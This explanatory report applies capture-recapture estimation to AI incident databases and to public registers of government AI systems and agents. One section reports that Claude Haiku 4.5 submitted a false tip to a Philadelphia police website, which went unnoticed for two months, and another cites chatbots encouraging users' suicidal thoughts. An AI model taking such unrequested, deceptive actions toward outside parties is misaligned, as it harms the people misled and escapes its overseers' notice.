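AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar repository. Anyone can submit a case, and curators review it before publishing. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). By September 2024, AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues", according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

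The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated list. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have. The OECD gives two different figures for new cases, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. The Anti-Corruption Report's figure of roughly 330 a month, or about 11 a day, supports the lower one.

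The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues compiled from 17 source channels, covers a narrower subject and has 487 records. MIT's AI Incident Tracker only adds labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a separate fifth list. An analyst who compared those two would find every tracker case in the database and wrongly conclude that no incidents were missing.

### The missing overlap count

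Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the first three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together contained 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. If all 9,001 are real and distinct, the two edited databases together are at most 32% complete.

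Those totals don't include the number of incidents that the OECD's monitor shares with the other two, which appears to be unpublished. The estimate depends almost entirely on this overlap. If the overlap is m, the monitor has 6,129 + m incidents, and the two-list formula gives 2,872 × (6,129 + m) / m.

| Incidents shared (assumed) | Estimated total | Estimated unseen count |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38,100 | 29,100 |
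| 1,000 | 20,500 | 11,500 |
| 2,000 | 11,700 | 2,700 |

Someone could probably find the real overlap without much work. Allmendinger and colleagues have released their data and matching instructions. An official file also links records in the AI Incident Database to those in the OECD's database, which is one of the sources for *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a developer's collection of security cases.

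A wider search of the news finds far more incidents. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, searched hundreds of millions of English and Chinese records and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. In a test, their procedure split 351 known incidents into 476 groups. If it splits incidents at the same rate everywhere, the reports cover about 40,000 incidents. RiskNet includes risks that have not yet caused harm, so its count isn't directly comparable with 9,001. But about two-thirds of the reports came from a single commercial collection of Chinese news, which suggests that the other databases miss much of what the Chinese press covers.

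### Do the databases meet the premises?

The databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms. The OECD separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. AIAAIC also includes controversies, and *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) describes an AIAAIC entry, about authors' ethics and how journals screen papers, that does not meet the OECD's definition. In the Agent Incident Registry, 285 of the 487 records are vulnerabilities researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of those 285 harmed anyone. Records that only one list would accept raise the estimate, as false records do. An analyst would have to limit every list to the cases that all the definitions cover, as Allmendinger and colleagues partly did by removing OECD events without actual harm.

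Matching errors probably raise the estimate too. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when unsure, which is sensible for a catalogue but tends to leave true matches unpaired. Inconsistent dates make this worse, because the OECD's monitor dates a case by its news report, while the other two try to give the date of the event. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date in the record, where both were known. Their search for similar records covered only 45 days either way, although records that cited the same article could match however far apart their dates were.

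Dependence between the lists has the opposite effect. The Kaleidoscope proceedings list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 entries, about 4% of the total, apparently in the AI Incident Database. The Agent Incident Registry draws on other incident databases. Even without such borrowing, a news agency story that runs worldwide can reach all three general databases within a week, because they all rely mainly on the press.

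Press attention is also very uneven. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents had only one report, while the most heavily covered had 151. Submitters, curators and automated news searches are all more likely to find heavily covered incidents, which lowers the estimate, as in the earlier example of prominent and obscure incidents. With careful matching and a common definition, an estimate from these databases would therefore probably be too low, even as a count of incidents reported in the news.

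The assumption that every case has some chance of being found is false for harms that stay private. AIAAIC excludes these harms by definition because, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes, it requires an event "that becomes public". The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that many incidents are never disclosed publicly and that those reported in the media are probably a small subset.

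Conversations with chatbots about self-harm show how small that subset can be. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had six matching cases about individuals. The OECD's monitor had three, after the researchers removed duplicates and articles that didn't describe a specific case. If all three were among the six, the two-list formula would give a total of six. The researchers estimated about 4 million such conversations, using OpenAI's figures about its own users.

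The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because most of the database cases involved physical self-harm or suicide and most of the conversations presumably did not. The 4 million figure is also based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does. Still, no plausible correction for dependence would raise six to millions. The databases had almost no chance of including an ordinary conversation of this kind, and only the companies had the records.

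### What duplicate reports can reveal

Kumar and colleagues argue that the duplicates they merged can't show how many events were "never disclosed or never found", because their source channels overlap and were not random samples. They are right about undisclosed events, which could not appear in any of the 17 channels because every channel consists of disclosures.

Capture-recapture can estimate how many disclosed events the team missed. It works from the overlap between lists and doesn't require random samples. The team collected 602 candidates for 487 events, so 115 were duplicates. Suppose each duplicate was the second report of a different event and came from a different channel from the first. Then 372 events were in one channel and 115 were in two. Chao's lower bound for 17 lists would be 16/17 × 372² / (2 × 115), or about 566 missed events.

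That figure is not reliable as it stands. The duplicates may be concentrated in a few famous events, in which case the calculation would be different. The channels also cover very different material, which can make Chao's bound far too high. For example, a court case about a chatbot is unlikely to appear in a software security advisory. Curators may also not bother to record an event again when they recognise it, which would make the overlap too small.

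An analyst could use the registry's record of merge decisions to replace some of these guesses with counts. To estimate properly how many events were missed, the team would have to search each channel separately and record everything it found, including events it already knew about. This estimate would cover only publicly disclosed events. Kumar and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for disclosed events that were never found but correct for undisclosed events, which are likely to worry a regulator most.

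### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic published an account of this and similar actions on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

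During those two months, no public database could realistically have included the incident. The police had the tip but had no reason to think an AI model had written it. Anthropic presumably had a record of what the model did, but nobody there had noticed the problem. An analyst who compared news-based databases in August would have been estimating a population that did not include this case, even if the lists met the other premises.

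Newspaper coverage after the announcement made the incident very easy to find, so it could reach every press-based list at nearly the same time and for the same reason. In the invented example, lists of 400 and 300 incidents with an overlap of 120 gave an estimate of 1,000. If both lists add the false tip, the estimate becomes 401 × 301 / 121, or about 998. If a company disclosed ten such incidents and both lists added them all, the estimate would fall to about 978, even though the public would have learned that AI models had been doing things nobody had noticed.

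A false tip in a spam folder might not count as an incident on every list. The AI Incident Database could class it as a near-harm, the OECD as a hazard and AIAAIC as a controversy. It would probably fall below the threshold in the state laws on serious incidents.

To find other cases like it, investigators would need records from both developers and the owners of outside websites. A developer could search its logs for forms that its models had submitted to those websites, and the owners could check what they received, though they would have to include their spam folders. The owners' list would resemble the end state in Theodoro's test, since it wouldn't depend on the developer's monitoring.

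### Lists that do not come from the news

The most obvious list of another kind is the set of incident reports that companies must file by law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives large developers of frontier models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gave August 2026 as the date the Act's reporting provisions take effect, although the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

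These files will be narrow. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two American laws cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies. None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and the European reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine them. Only the authorities can do the matching, but they could publish the counts without revealing details. If a regulator had 30 reports and found 12 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, that would be useful evidence that the database was about 40% complete for serious incidents at those companies. It would provide little evidence about minor incidents, which journalists are less likely to cover. Even for serious incidents, the lists may be dependent, since a company may be quicker to file a report once a journalist has called.

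Companies' own complaint and bug records would be much richer. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, calls these records "incident analogues" in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data with one another, but after eight years they mostly have not. A written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the companies that know most about AI failures have a strong reason not to document them. Fear of lawsuits may also keep incidents out of statutory reports, and then both lists would miss the same cases. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where sharing is already customary. The non-profit MITRE runs a confidential site where companies can report attacks on their AI systems.

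Public companies also have to describe their risks in filings for investors, but these filings contain few incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies with filings before and after the incident, and the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%).

Court records and complaints to public bodies come from the people who were harmed, so they could include cases that a company would rather not discuss. They aren't independent of press coverage, because journalists read lawsuits and people sometimes sue after reading about a similar case. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. That would make the monitor more complete, but an analyst could no longer use the rulings as a separate list unless the OECD recorded where each case came from.

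Insurance claims might be a better source, since people file them to get money whether or not a journalist is interested. But Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If policies exclude such claims, fewer people will file them, and insurers' records will become less complete just as AI use grows.

Aviation shows how complete reporting can be in a mature system with many reporters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%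 that someone else had also reported. AI reporting may never be as complete, because a collision with a bird is much easier to recognise than a biased hiring decision.

### Automated-vehicle crashes

Crashes of automated vehicles are the best candidate for a real estimate, because a crash is a physical event with a time and place, and few companies operate such vehicles. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects its own reports from companies testing automated vehicles there. An analyst could define the population as crashes of these vehicles on California's public roads in one year, keep those that meet both agencies' reporting rules, and match the two sets of reports by company, vehicle, date and location.

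The same company writes both reports, so a crash that its staff overlook or decide not to report will be missing from both files. The overlap will therefore mostly show how consistent the company's paperwork is. Suppose that the federal file has 180 crashes, California's has 170 and they share 165. The two-list formula estimates a total of about 185 crashes. The two files together already contain 185, so the records look complete.

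A third list from the police would be a better test. Suppose officers recorded 60 crashes of these vehicles, and 48 of them are in at least one of the company files. Lists that depend on each other should be merged, so we combine the two company files into one list of 185 crashes and compare it with the police list. The company files are then about 80% complete (48 / 60), and the estimated total is 185 × 60 / 48, or about 231. The three lists together contain 197 crashes, so about 34 are on none of them.

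This estimate is probably still too low, because police are more likely to attend serious crashes, which companies are also less likely to leave out. The analyst could estimate injury crashes and minor ones separately, or add insurance claims, which should include more of the minor ones. If police officers often forget to record that a vehicle was automated, the police list will be short, but this won't bias the estimate as long as forgetting is unrelated to whether the company reported the crash. Matching the federal and state files isn't enough, but with police or insurance records an analyst would have a well-defined population, accurate matching and a list whose errors have different causes.

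### From a count to a rate

Estimating unseen incidents corrects the incident count, but a rate also requires a measure of use. Santoro calls this the denominator problem. It is mostly not a problem for automated vehicles, because regulators can learn how far they have driven. If the vehicles in the invented example drove 20 million miles, the 185 crashes the companies reported give a rate of 9.3 per million miles, and the estimated total of 231 gives 11.6.

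For most other AI systems, nobody knows the denominator. Santoro notes that almost every large American employer uses software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences. In hospitals, one could count every model output, every decision a clinician makes with AI advice, or every patient whose care involves AI. Counting outputs would give a much lower injury rate than counting patients, because a single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs.

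The number of incidents can rise while the incident rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful or inadequate chatbot responses to users seeking support over self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought that support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals, because a stable reporting bias cancels out when comparing two years. If a database held 10% of incidents in both years, an analyst could measure the growth in incidents without estimating the unseen count. But completeness may not be stable. The OECD changed how it classifies news in November 2024 and is still reprocessing older cases, and a famous lawsuit can make journalists look for similar stories. Capture-recapture could help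 by estimating completeness separately for each year, though only for incidents that had some chance of becoming public.

A count of incidents also doesn't measure total harm, because one entry may involve a single person and another thousands. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a model that uses which reporting systems recorded each incident, together with the number of deaths, to estimate the total numbers of incidents and deaths. A version for AI could use the number of people harmed, but incident databases often don't include it. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that just 12 database entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised a wider problem.

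## AI systems and agents missing from registers

An agency that uses an AI system usually knows about it, so a government can check its register by asking its agencies. The Netherlands launched a public Algorithm Register in 2022, which lists algorithms used by public bodies, whether or not they involve AI. In 2024 the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, asked 70 government organisations to report every AI system they were using or had tried in the past five years, and all replied. They reported 433 systems, of which only 22 (5%) were in the register (*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

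Twenty-two AI systems appeared in both the survey and the register, and another 411 appeared only in the survey. The two lists cannot be used to estimate the total because the auditors did not publish how many AI systems these organisations had registered but not reported to them.

If the 433 systems are a fair sample of all the AI systems at these organisations, the register holds about 5% of them, or between 3% and 7% after allowing for chance. But to estimate the total, an analyst would have to divide the number of these organisations' AI systems in the register by that 5%, so each system found only in the register would add about 20 to the estimate.

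| AI systems only in the register (assumed) | Total if odds ratio is 0.5 | Total if odds ratio is 1 | Total if odds ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 485 | 531 | 625 |
| 10 | 536 | 630 | 817 |
| 20 | 640 | 827 | 1,200 |

Using the size of the whole register instead would be a serious mistake, and the formula would give about 13,300 AI systems. The register had 675 entries on January 1, 2025, a few months after the survey, but many came from municipalities, which the auditors did not survey, and some of the algorithms were not AI.

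An odds ratio above 1 seems more likely than one below 1, because the same organisations supplied both lists. An office with good records can easily answer the auditors and fill in the register, while a disorganised one may do neither. The auditors did not check whether the answers were complete. One organisation told them that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software. An agency can therefore acquire an AI system without knowing it, and that system would be on neither list.

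### What counts as a missing system

Of the 433 systems, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had been abandoned, and the status of five was unknown. The register held 22 of the systems, so it can include at most 18% of those in use. The auditors judged that 140 of the 433 directly affected citizens or businesses, and the register can include at most 16% of those. The organisations rated 30 of their current systems as high-risk, and the register might include anywhere from none to 22 of them.

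The government made a similar point in its answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). Some AI systems are exempt from registration, such as experiments that affect nobody outside the agency, so the survey doesn't show what share of the systems that should be registered are missing. This is correct, but members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, missed this distinction when they later asked about the audit, and described the 5% as the share of high-risk systems in the register.

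The register's completeness for the benefits agency UWV depends on which AI systems are counted. UWV reported using ten, four of which served clients. By November 2024 all four were in the register, which made it 40% complete for UWV's reported systems and 100% complete for those that served clients. By then UWV had removed three of the ten from its own list, because it had switched off the AI components in the office programs Jira, Confluence and Trello. It had also started using two other systems.

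Some of the reported systems may not have been systems. The government said most of the agriculture ministry's entries were experiments or explorations that had led to no practical steps, although the auditors counted them as ongoing experiments. An analyst counting working systems would have to remove these entries as false records.

A later study gives a much higher figure for the same register. Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues (2025), in *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI*, found 81 uses of generative AI by Dutch public bodies. They had risk categories from the register for 39 of these uses, so at least 48% were registered. But they used the register to find cases, along with web searches and an online survey, so their list isn't an independent check. To test the register, they would have to report how many of the 39 they also found by other means.

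Their study also covered a different population. Municipalities accounted for 34 of the 81 uses. The researchers found no discontinued uses, whereas a third of the systems in the audit had ended. Public sources may often leave out projects that stopped.

### A search inside one agency

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) comes closer to providing a complete table. According to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer), an RVO task force looked for algorithms and AI systems that had been in operation up to the end of March and found 38, of which RVO published nine. RVO had published 13 in total, so four of those were apparently not among the 38.

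| | Published in the register | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the task force | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Not found by the task force | 4 | 13 (estimated) | 17 (estimated) |
| Total | 13 | 42 (estimated) | 55 (estimated) |

The two-list estimate is 38 × 13 / 9, or about 55. It falls to 48 with an odds ratio of 0.5 and rises to 68 with an odds ratio of 2.

None of these figures is reliable, because the task force's purpose was to get algorithms into the register. If RVO published all nine because the task force had found them, they are referrals, and an analyst should set them aside before comparing the lists. That leaves 29 algorithms on one list, four on the other and none in common, so the formula gives no finite estimate. But RVO may have stopped using the other four before the search began, in which case they fall outside the population and there is no evidence that the task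 force missed anything. The published counts are compatible with a total of 38 or almost any larger number.

### Three years of American inventories

US federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The combined files had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched the entries across years. Matching was difficult because the 2024 file had no identifiers, 704 of the 2025 entries lacked them, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries with the same identifier or nearly the same title. They then used software to find more pairs with similar titles and descriptions, and one researcher reviewed the most similar pairs.

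They found 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. An analyst might be tempted to treat the two years as two lists.

| | In the 2025 inventory | Not in the 2025 inventory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2024 inventory | 1,332 | 801 | 2,133 |
| Not in the 2024 inventory | 2,279 | 1,370 (estimated) | 3,650 (estimated) |
| Total | 3,611 | 2,171 (estimated) | 5,780 (estimated) |

The estimated total is about 5,100 with an odds ratio of 0.5 and about 7,150 with an odds ratio of 2. These counts are a poor basis for estimating how many AI uses the government has failed to list, even though they come from careful matching.

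Agencies started and stopped using AI systems between the two inventories, so the population wasn't closed. The 801 unmatched entries from 2024 may describe systems that agencies had retired, renamed, merged or split. If the researchers found only 80% of the true matches, correcting for the missed ones would lower the estimate to about 4,630. Das, Vashistha and colleagues did not assume that an unmatched entry was a new or discontinued use.

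The same agencies also compile the inventory every year. An office that overlooks a system in 2024, or prefers not to mention it, will probably leave it out in 2025 too. The matches with the 2023 inventory suggest strong positive dependence between the lists. Among the uses listed in 2025, the odds ratio between being listed in 2023 and being listed in 2024 is about 3.6. New systems, which could not have been on either earlier list, account for part of this, so the ratio doesn't reflect only how agencies report.

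The comparison is more useful for studying how definitions change. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classified as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 44 (16%) were no longer in the equivalent "high-impact" category in 2025, although the agencies still listed them. A count limited to the most sensitive uses would have lost these 44. For common commercial software, the 2025 release has a separate file that records only whether each agency uses it for certain tasks, so individual uses can't be counted.

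Outside checks have found gaps but haven't counted the missing systems. Das, Vashistha and colleagues report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. An inventory would count towards the 15 whether it was missing one system or a hundred. Lurie and colleagues compared the inventories with notices about databases of personal records and requests to collect information from the public. These public records could in principle provide a second list, but the researchers had trouble following systems from one source to another because the sources had no shared identifiers and described systems at different levels of detail.

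### Canada's two registers

Canada has an official register of AI systems and an academic one. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official register, published in November 2025, describes 409 systems at 42 federal institutions, 86% of them for internal use. The academic register, led by Joanna Redden of Western University, had 303 tools in April 2024, and federal agencies used about 288 (95%) of them, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

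The estimate depends on how many systems the two registers share. The two-list formula would give about 590 federal systems if they shared 200, and about 1,180 if they shared 100. The official register appeared about 19 months after the count of 303, so some of the difference between the lists would come from new systems.

Even if the two registers were matched carefully, they would still have sources in common. Redden used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled their register from existing records, including answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, impact assessments and an inventory of public services. A system described in an answer to Parliament could easily end up in both registers, which would make the estimate too low.

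A better comparison would use only the parts of the lists that don't share a source. An analyst could take the systems that officials found through impact assessments and check how many of them Redden had also found in the news. That requires knowing where each entry came from. The government describes the register as an early version and consulted the public on it between January and March 2026, so it could still add this information.

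### Registers in Britain and elsewhere

In Britain, public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a later account published by the OECD, gives 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 from 73 public bodies. The number more than doubled after the government told departments to catch up on publishing, so the increase doesn't measure growth in AI use.

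The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year, and says it did. If so, the register covers the relevant tools on the departments' own lists, but it doesn't show how many the departments missed. The promise also excluded the public bodies attached to departments, although some of them must publish records too.

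Few countries have enough information to check, even roughly, how many government AI systems are missing from registers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three had a compulsory register of these uses, and another ten had a voluntary one. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that the systems listed in national registers and international collections overlapped only selectively.

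The limited overlap may arise partly because some records describe whole systems and others describe particular uses. International collections may also favour projects that somebody wanted to publicise, while national registers contain more routine ones. Das and Guha therefore warn against treating registers as censuses of government AI.

Germany has two national registers, but an analyst would struggle to judge whether they are independent. Neither publishes its deadlines or its rules for updating and reviewing entries, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026).

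### Systems that every list leaves out

Legal exemptions are a particular problem for capture-recapture because they tend to remove the same systems from every list. The Dutch auditors excluded AI for military and national security purposes from their survey, and the Dutch register has a category for algorithms exempt from publication. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, British bodies can withhold information that might endanger safety, hinder law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people cheat the system. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa expects that Canada may leave out some systems for similar reasons.

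An estimate of a country's "government AI systems" should therefore name the classes exempt from registration and exclude them from the population. The exemptions differ between countries and aren't always strict. Scassa found 13 policing entries in the Dutch register, including facial recognition and predictive policing.

Thresholds cause similar gaps. In Britain, a government tool needs a record only if it significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. When a member of parliament asked in 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to these records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A program that sorts an office's internal files could be missing from these records without anyone breaking a rule.

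Agencies often decide for themselves whether a system reaches a threshold, and they disagree. Three Dutch organisations told the auditors about fingerprint comparison systems. One rated its system minimal risk, another limited risk and the third high risk, although they may have used the systems for different purposes. Hoekstra and colleagues found seven Dutch bodies that had registered Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Two classified it as high-risk and five put it in the lowest category. A register limited to high-risk systems would have left out those five deployments. The auditors also pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category, because high-risk systems must meet stricter requirements.

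The EU AI Act creates a database with thresholds of this kind. Article 49 requires providers of high-risk systems in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and public benefits, to register them. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies that only use one don't have to. For the private sector, the database will therefore list products, not deployments. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

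The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2026, and government systems already in use by then had until 2030 to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has urged organisations to prepare faster despite a possible partial delay until mid-2027.

Registration in the Dutch national register is not legally required. The responsible minister decided in September 2025 that a law was not yet needed, partly because ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. By then the register had grown to 1,000 algorithms. The minister also asked the government's internal auditors to test how complete it was, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

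### Why agents are harder to count

AI agents are harder to register than most government systems because employees can set them up in minutes and delete them the same day. Scassa notes that Canada still has to decide how its register should record them.

Several kinds of list contain some information about agents, but an entry means something different in each. Catalogues such as the AI Agent Index describe prominent agent products. Public registries of tool servers list programs that connect agents to services such as calendars and databases. Internet scans find servers that respond to requests from outside. Some organisations also run discovery tools that search their own networks and accounts for agents.

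Before comparing these lists, an analyst would have to choose one unit, such as an agent that a particular organisation has set up for a particular task, and rebuild both lists to fit it. One product in a catalogue may correspond to thousands of agents in companies' records, and an agent may use ten tool servers or none. If a scan finds 500 servers, a catalogue has 50 products, and five of the servers match products, the result of 500 × 50 / 5, or 5,000, is not an estimate of the number of agents.

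Private agents will be missing from most of these lists. An agent that a bank built for its own staff won't be in a public catalogue, and an internet scan can't reach it behind the bank's firewall. The bank's discovery tool might find it, but probably wouldn't find an agent that an employee runs on a home computer with a personal account. The Dutch auditors excluded such personal use from their survey, as did Hoekstra and colleagues. One official told Hoekstra and colleagues that if the organisation blocked these tools, employees would find another way to use them, and it would no longer know about that use at all.

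Even a thorough search can miss short-lived agents. If an agent runs for four minutes at a random time during a week, a scan at a single moment has about a 0.04% chance of finding it. If 1,000 such agents ran that week, the scan would usually find none of them. A second scan would do no better, and the two would almost never find the same agent. Scanning more often would help, but counting something that lasts, such as the accounts and permissions that agents use, would be more practical.

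### A precedent from internet addresses

Researchers have estimated a large hidden population on the internet before. *Capturing Ghosts* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2014) estimated how many addresses were in use under IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, which was running out of unassigned addresses. A scan can message every address and record which ones reply, but many computers ignore such messages. The researchers called addresses that were in use but unobserved "ghosts".

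They combined scans with network traffic records and server logs. These sources miss addresses for different reasons. For example, an address that ignores a scan can still appear in a server's log when its user visits a website. They used log-linear models that allowed for dependence between the sources, and estimated that about 1.2 billion addresses were in use, or 45% of those that could receive traffic from the public internet. They tested the method with Hook and Regal's check, treating each source in turn as the whole population.

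Counting agents would be harder than counting internet addresses. An address is an exact identifier, so the researchers could match records without comparing names or descriptions, although they had to filter out forged addresses from the traffic records. The number of addresses that can receive traffic also sets an upper limit on the estimate, and there is no such limit for agents.

The internet study also shows why the unit of counting matters. A household's laptops and phones often share a single public address, so an accurate count of addresses can be far below the number of devices. Similarly, a company might run thousands of agents through one server. Scans and server logs could help estimate the number of such servers, but an analyst would need the company's records to count the agents behind them.

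## What a regulator can claim about an inventory's completeness

A regulator whose register lists 500 AI systems could make four different claims about it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We hold 500 entries." | A count of the entries |
| "At least 500 systems are in use." | Checks that the entries describe 500 different systems, that each meets the definition, and that somebody still uses it |
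| "The register is 40% complete." | An estimate of how many systems are missing from it |
| "No system of this kind is in use." | Evidence that the number of missing systems is zero |

The regulator can establish the number of entries, and the minimum number of systems, by checking the entries. Claims about completeness and absence concern systems that are not on the register, so even perfect checks of its entries can't support them. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026) make this point about solar panel registries in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, since an installation that nobody registered can't fail a consistency check.

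It is especially hard to show that no one uses a system. Suppose a minister says that none of a country's 200 public bodies uses emotion recognition, and inspectors who visit 40 bodies chosen at random find no sign of it. The regulator could claim, with 95% confidence, only that no more than 12 of the 200 use it. If only one body used it, inspectors would have to visit 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

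### Making one list a random sample

A regulator can best support a claim about completeness by making one of the lists a random sample. Drawing the sample at random makes it independent of the register, whereas lists that weren't designed for this purpose may depend on each other in ways nobody can measure. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, call this kind of design the only sure way to get independence in practice.

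Suppose the register's 500 entries come from the 200 public bodies. The regulator draws 40 bodies at random, and inspectors read their contracts, search their software and interview their staff. They find 250 AI systems, of which 100 are on the register. The regulator can therefore estimate that the register is about 40% complete and that the 200 bodies have about 1,250 systems in total (500 / 0.40).

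This is the two-list formula, with the inspectors' findings as the second list. Every system had a one-in-five chance of being in an inspected body, whether or not it was registered and however obscure it was. The lists are therefore independent, every system has the same chance of being on the inspectors' list, and no system is impossible to find. This holds only if the inspectors find everything in the bodies they visit and the 200 bodies are the whole population.

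The regulator can also use the fact that it already knows about 500 systems and only has to estimate the rest. Inspectors found 150 unregistered systems in a fifth of the bodies, which suggests 750 in all of them:

total = registered + unregistered systems found / share of bodies inspected = 500 + 150 / 0.2 = 1,250.

The two calculations give exactly the same result because the inspected bodies happen to account for a fifth of the register's entries. In other samples, the results would differ somewhat.

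The biostatistician Robert Lyles and his colleagues developed this approach for disease surveillance and call the random sample an "anchor stream". *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, only 12 of which were on the hospitals' list.

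The other 19 recurrences were among 188 sampled patients not on the list, a rate of about 10%. Applying that rate to all 965 unlisted patients gives 97.5 recurrences, which brings the total to 161.5, with a 95% interval of 130.1 to 203.5. The hospitals' list was therefore about 40% complete. Chapman's formula gave almost the same total, 159.0, but a much wider interval of 119.7 to 263.0. The random sample alone gave 159.5, with an interval of 113.1 to 205.9.

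A regulator with several incomplete lists can pool them before comparing them with the sample (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*). Dependence among the lists then doesn't matter, because the sample is independent of all of them.

### Why the number of bodies matters more than the number of systems

The cancer researchers had a list of every patient and could sample them one by one. A regulator has no list of every AI system, so it has to sample the bodies that use them. A body that neglects the register will probably leave out all its systems, so 250 systems from 40 bodies are less informative than 250 sampled individually.

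Suppose that 30 of the inspected bodies each have one unregistered system and the other ten each have 12, which makes 150. The variance of the estimated total is

variance = M² × (1 − k / M) × s² / k,

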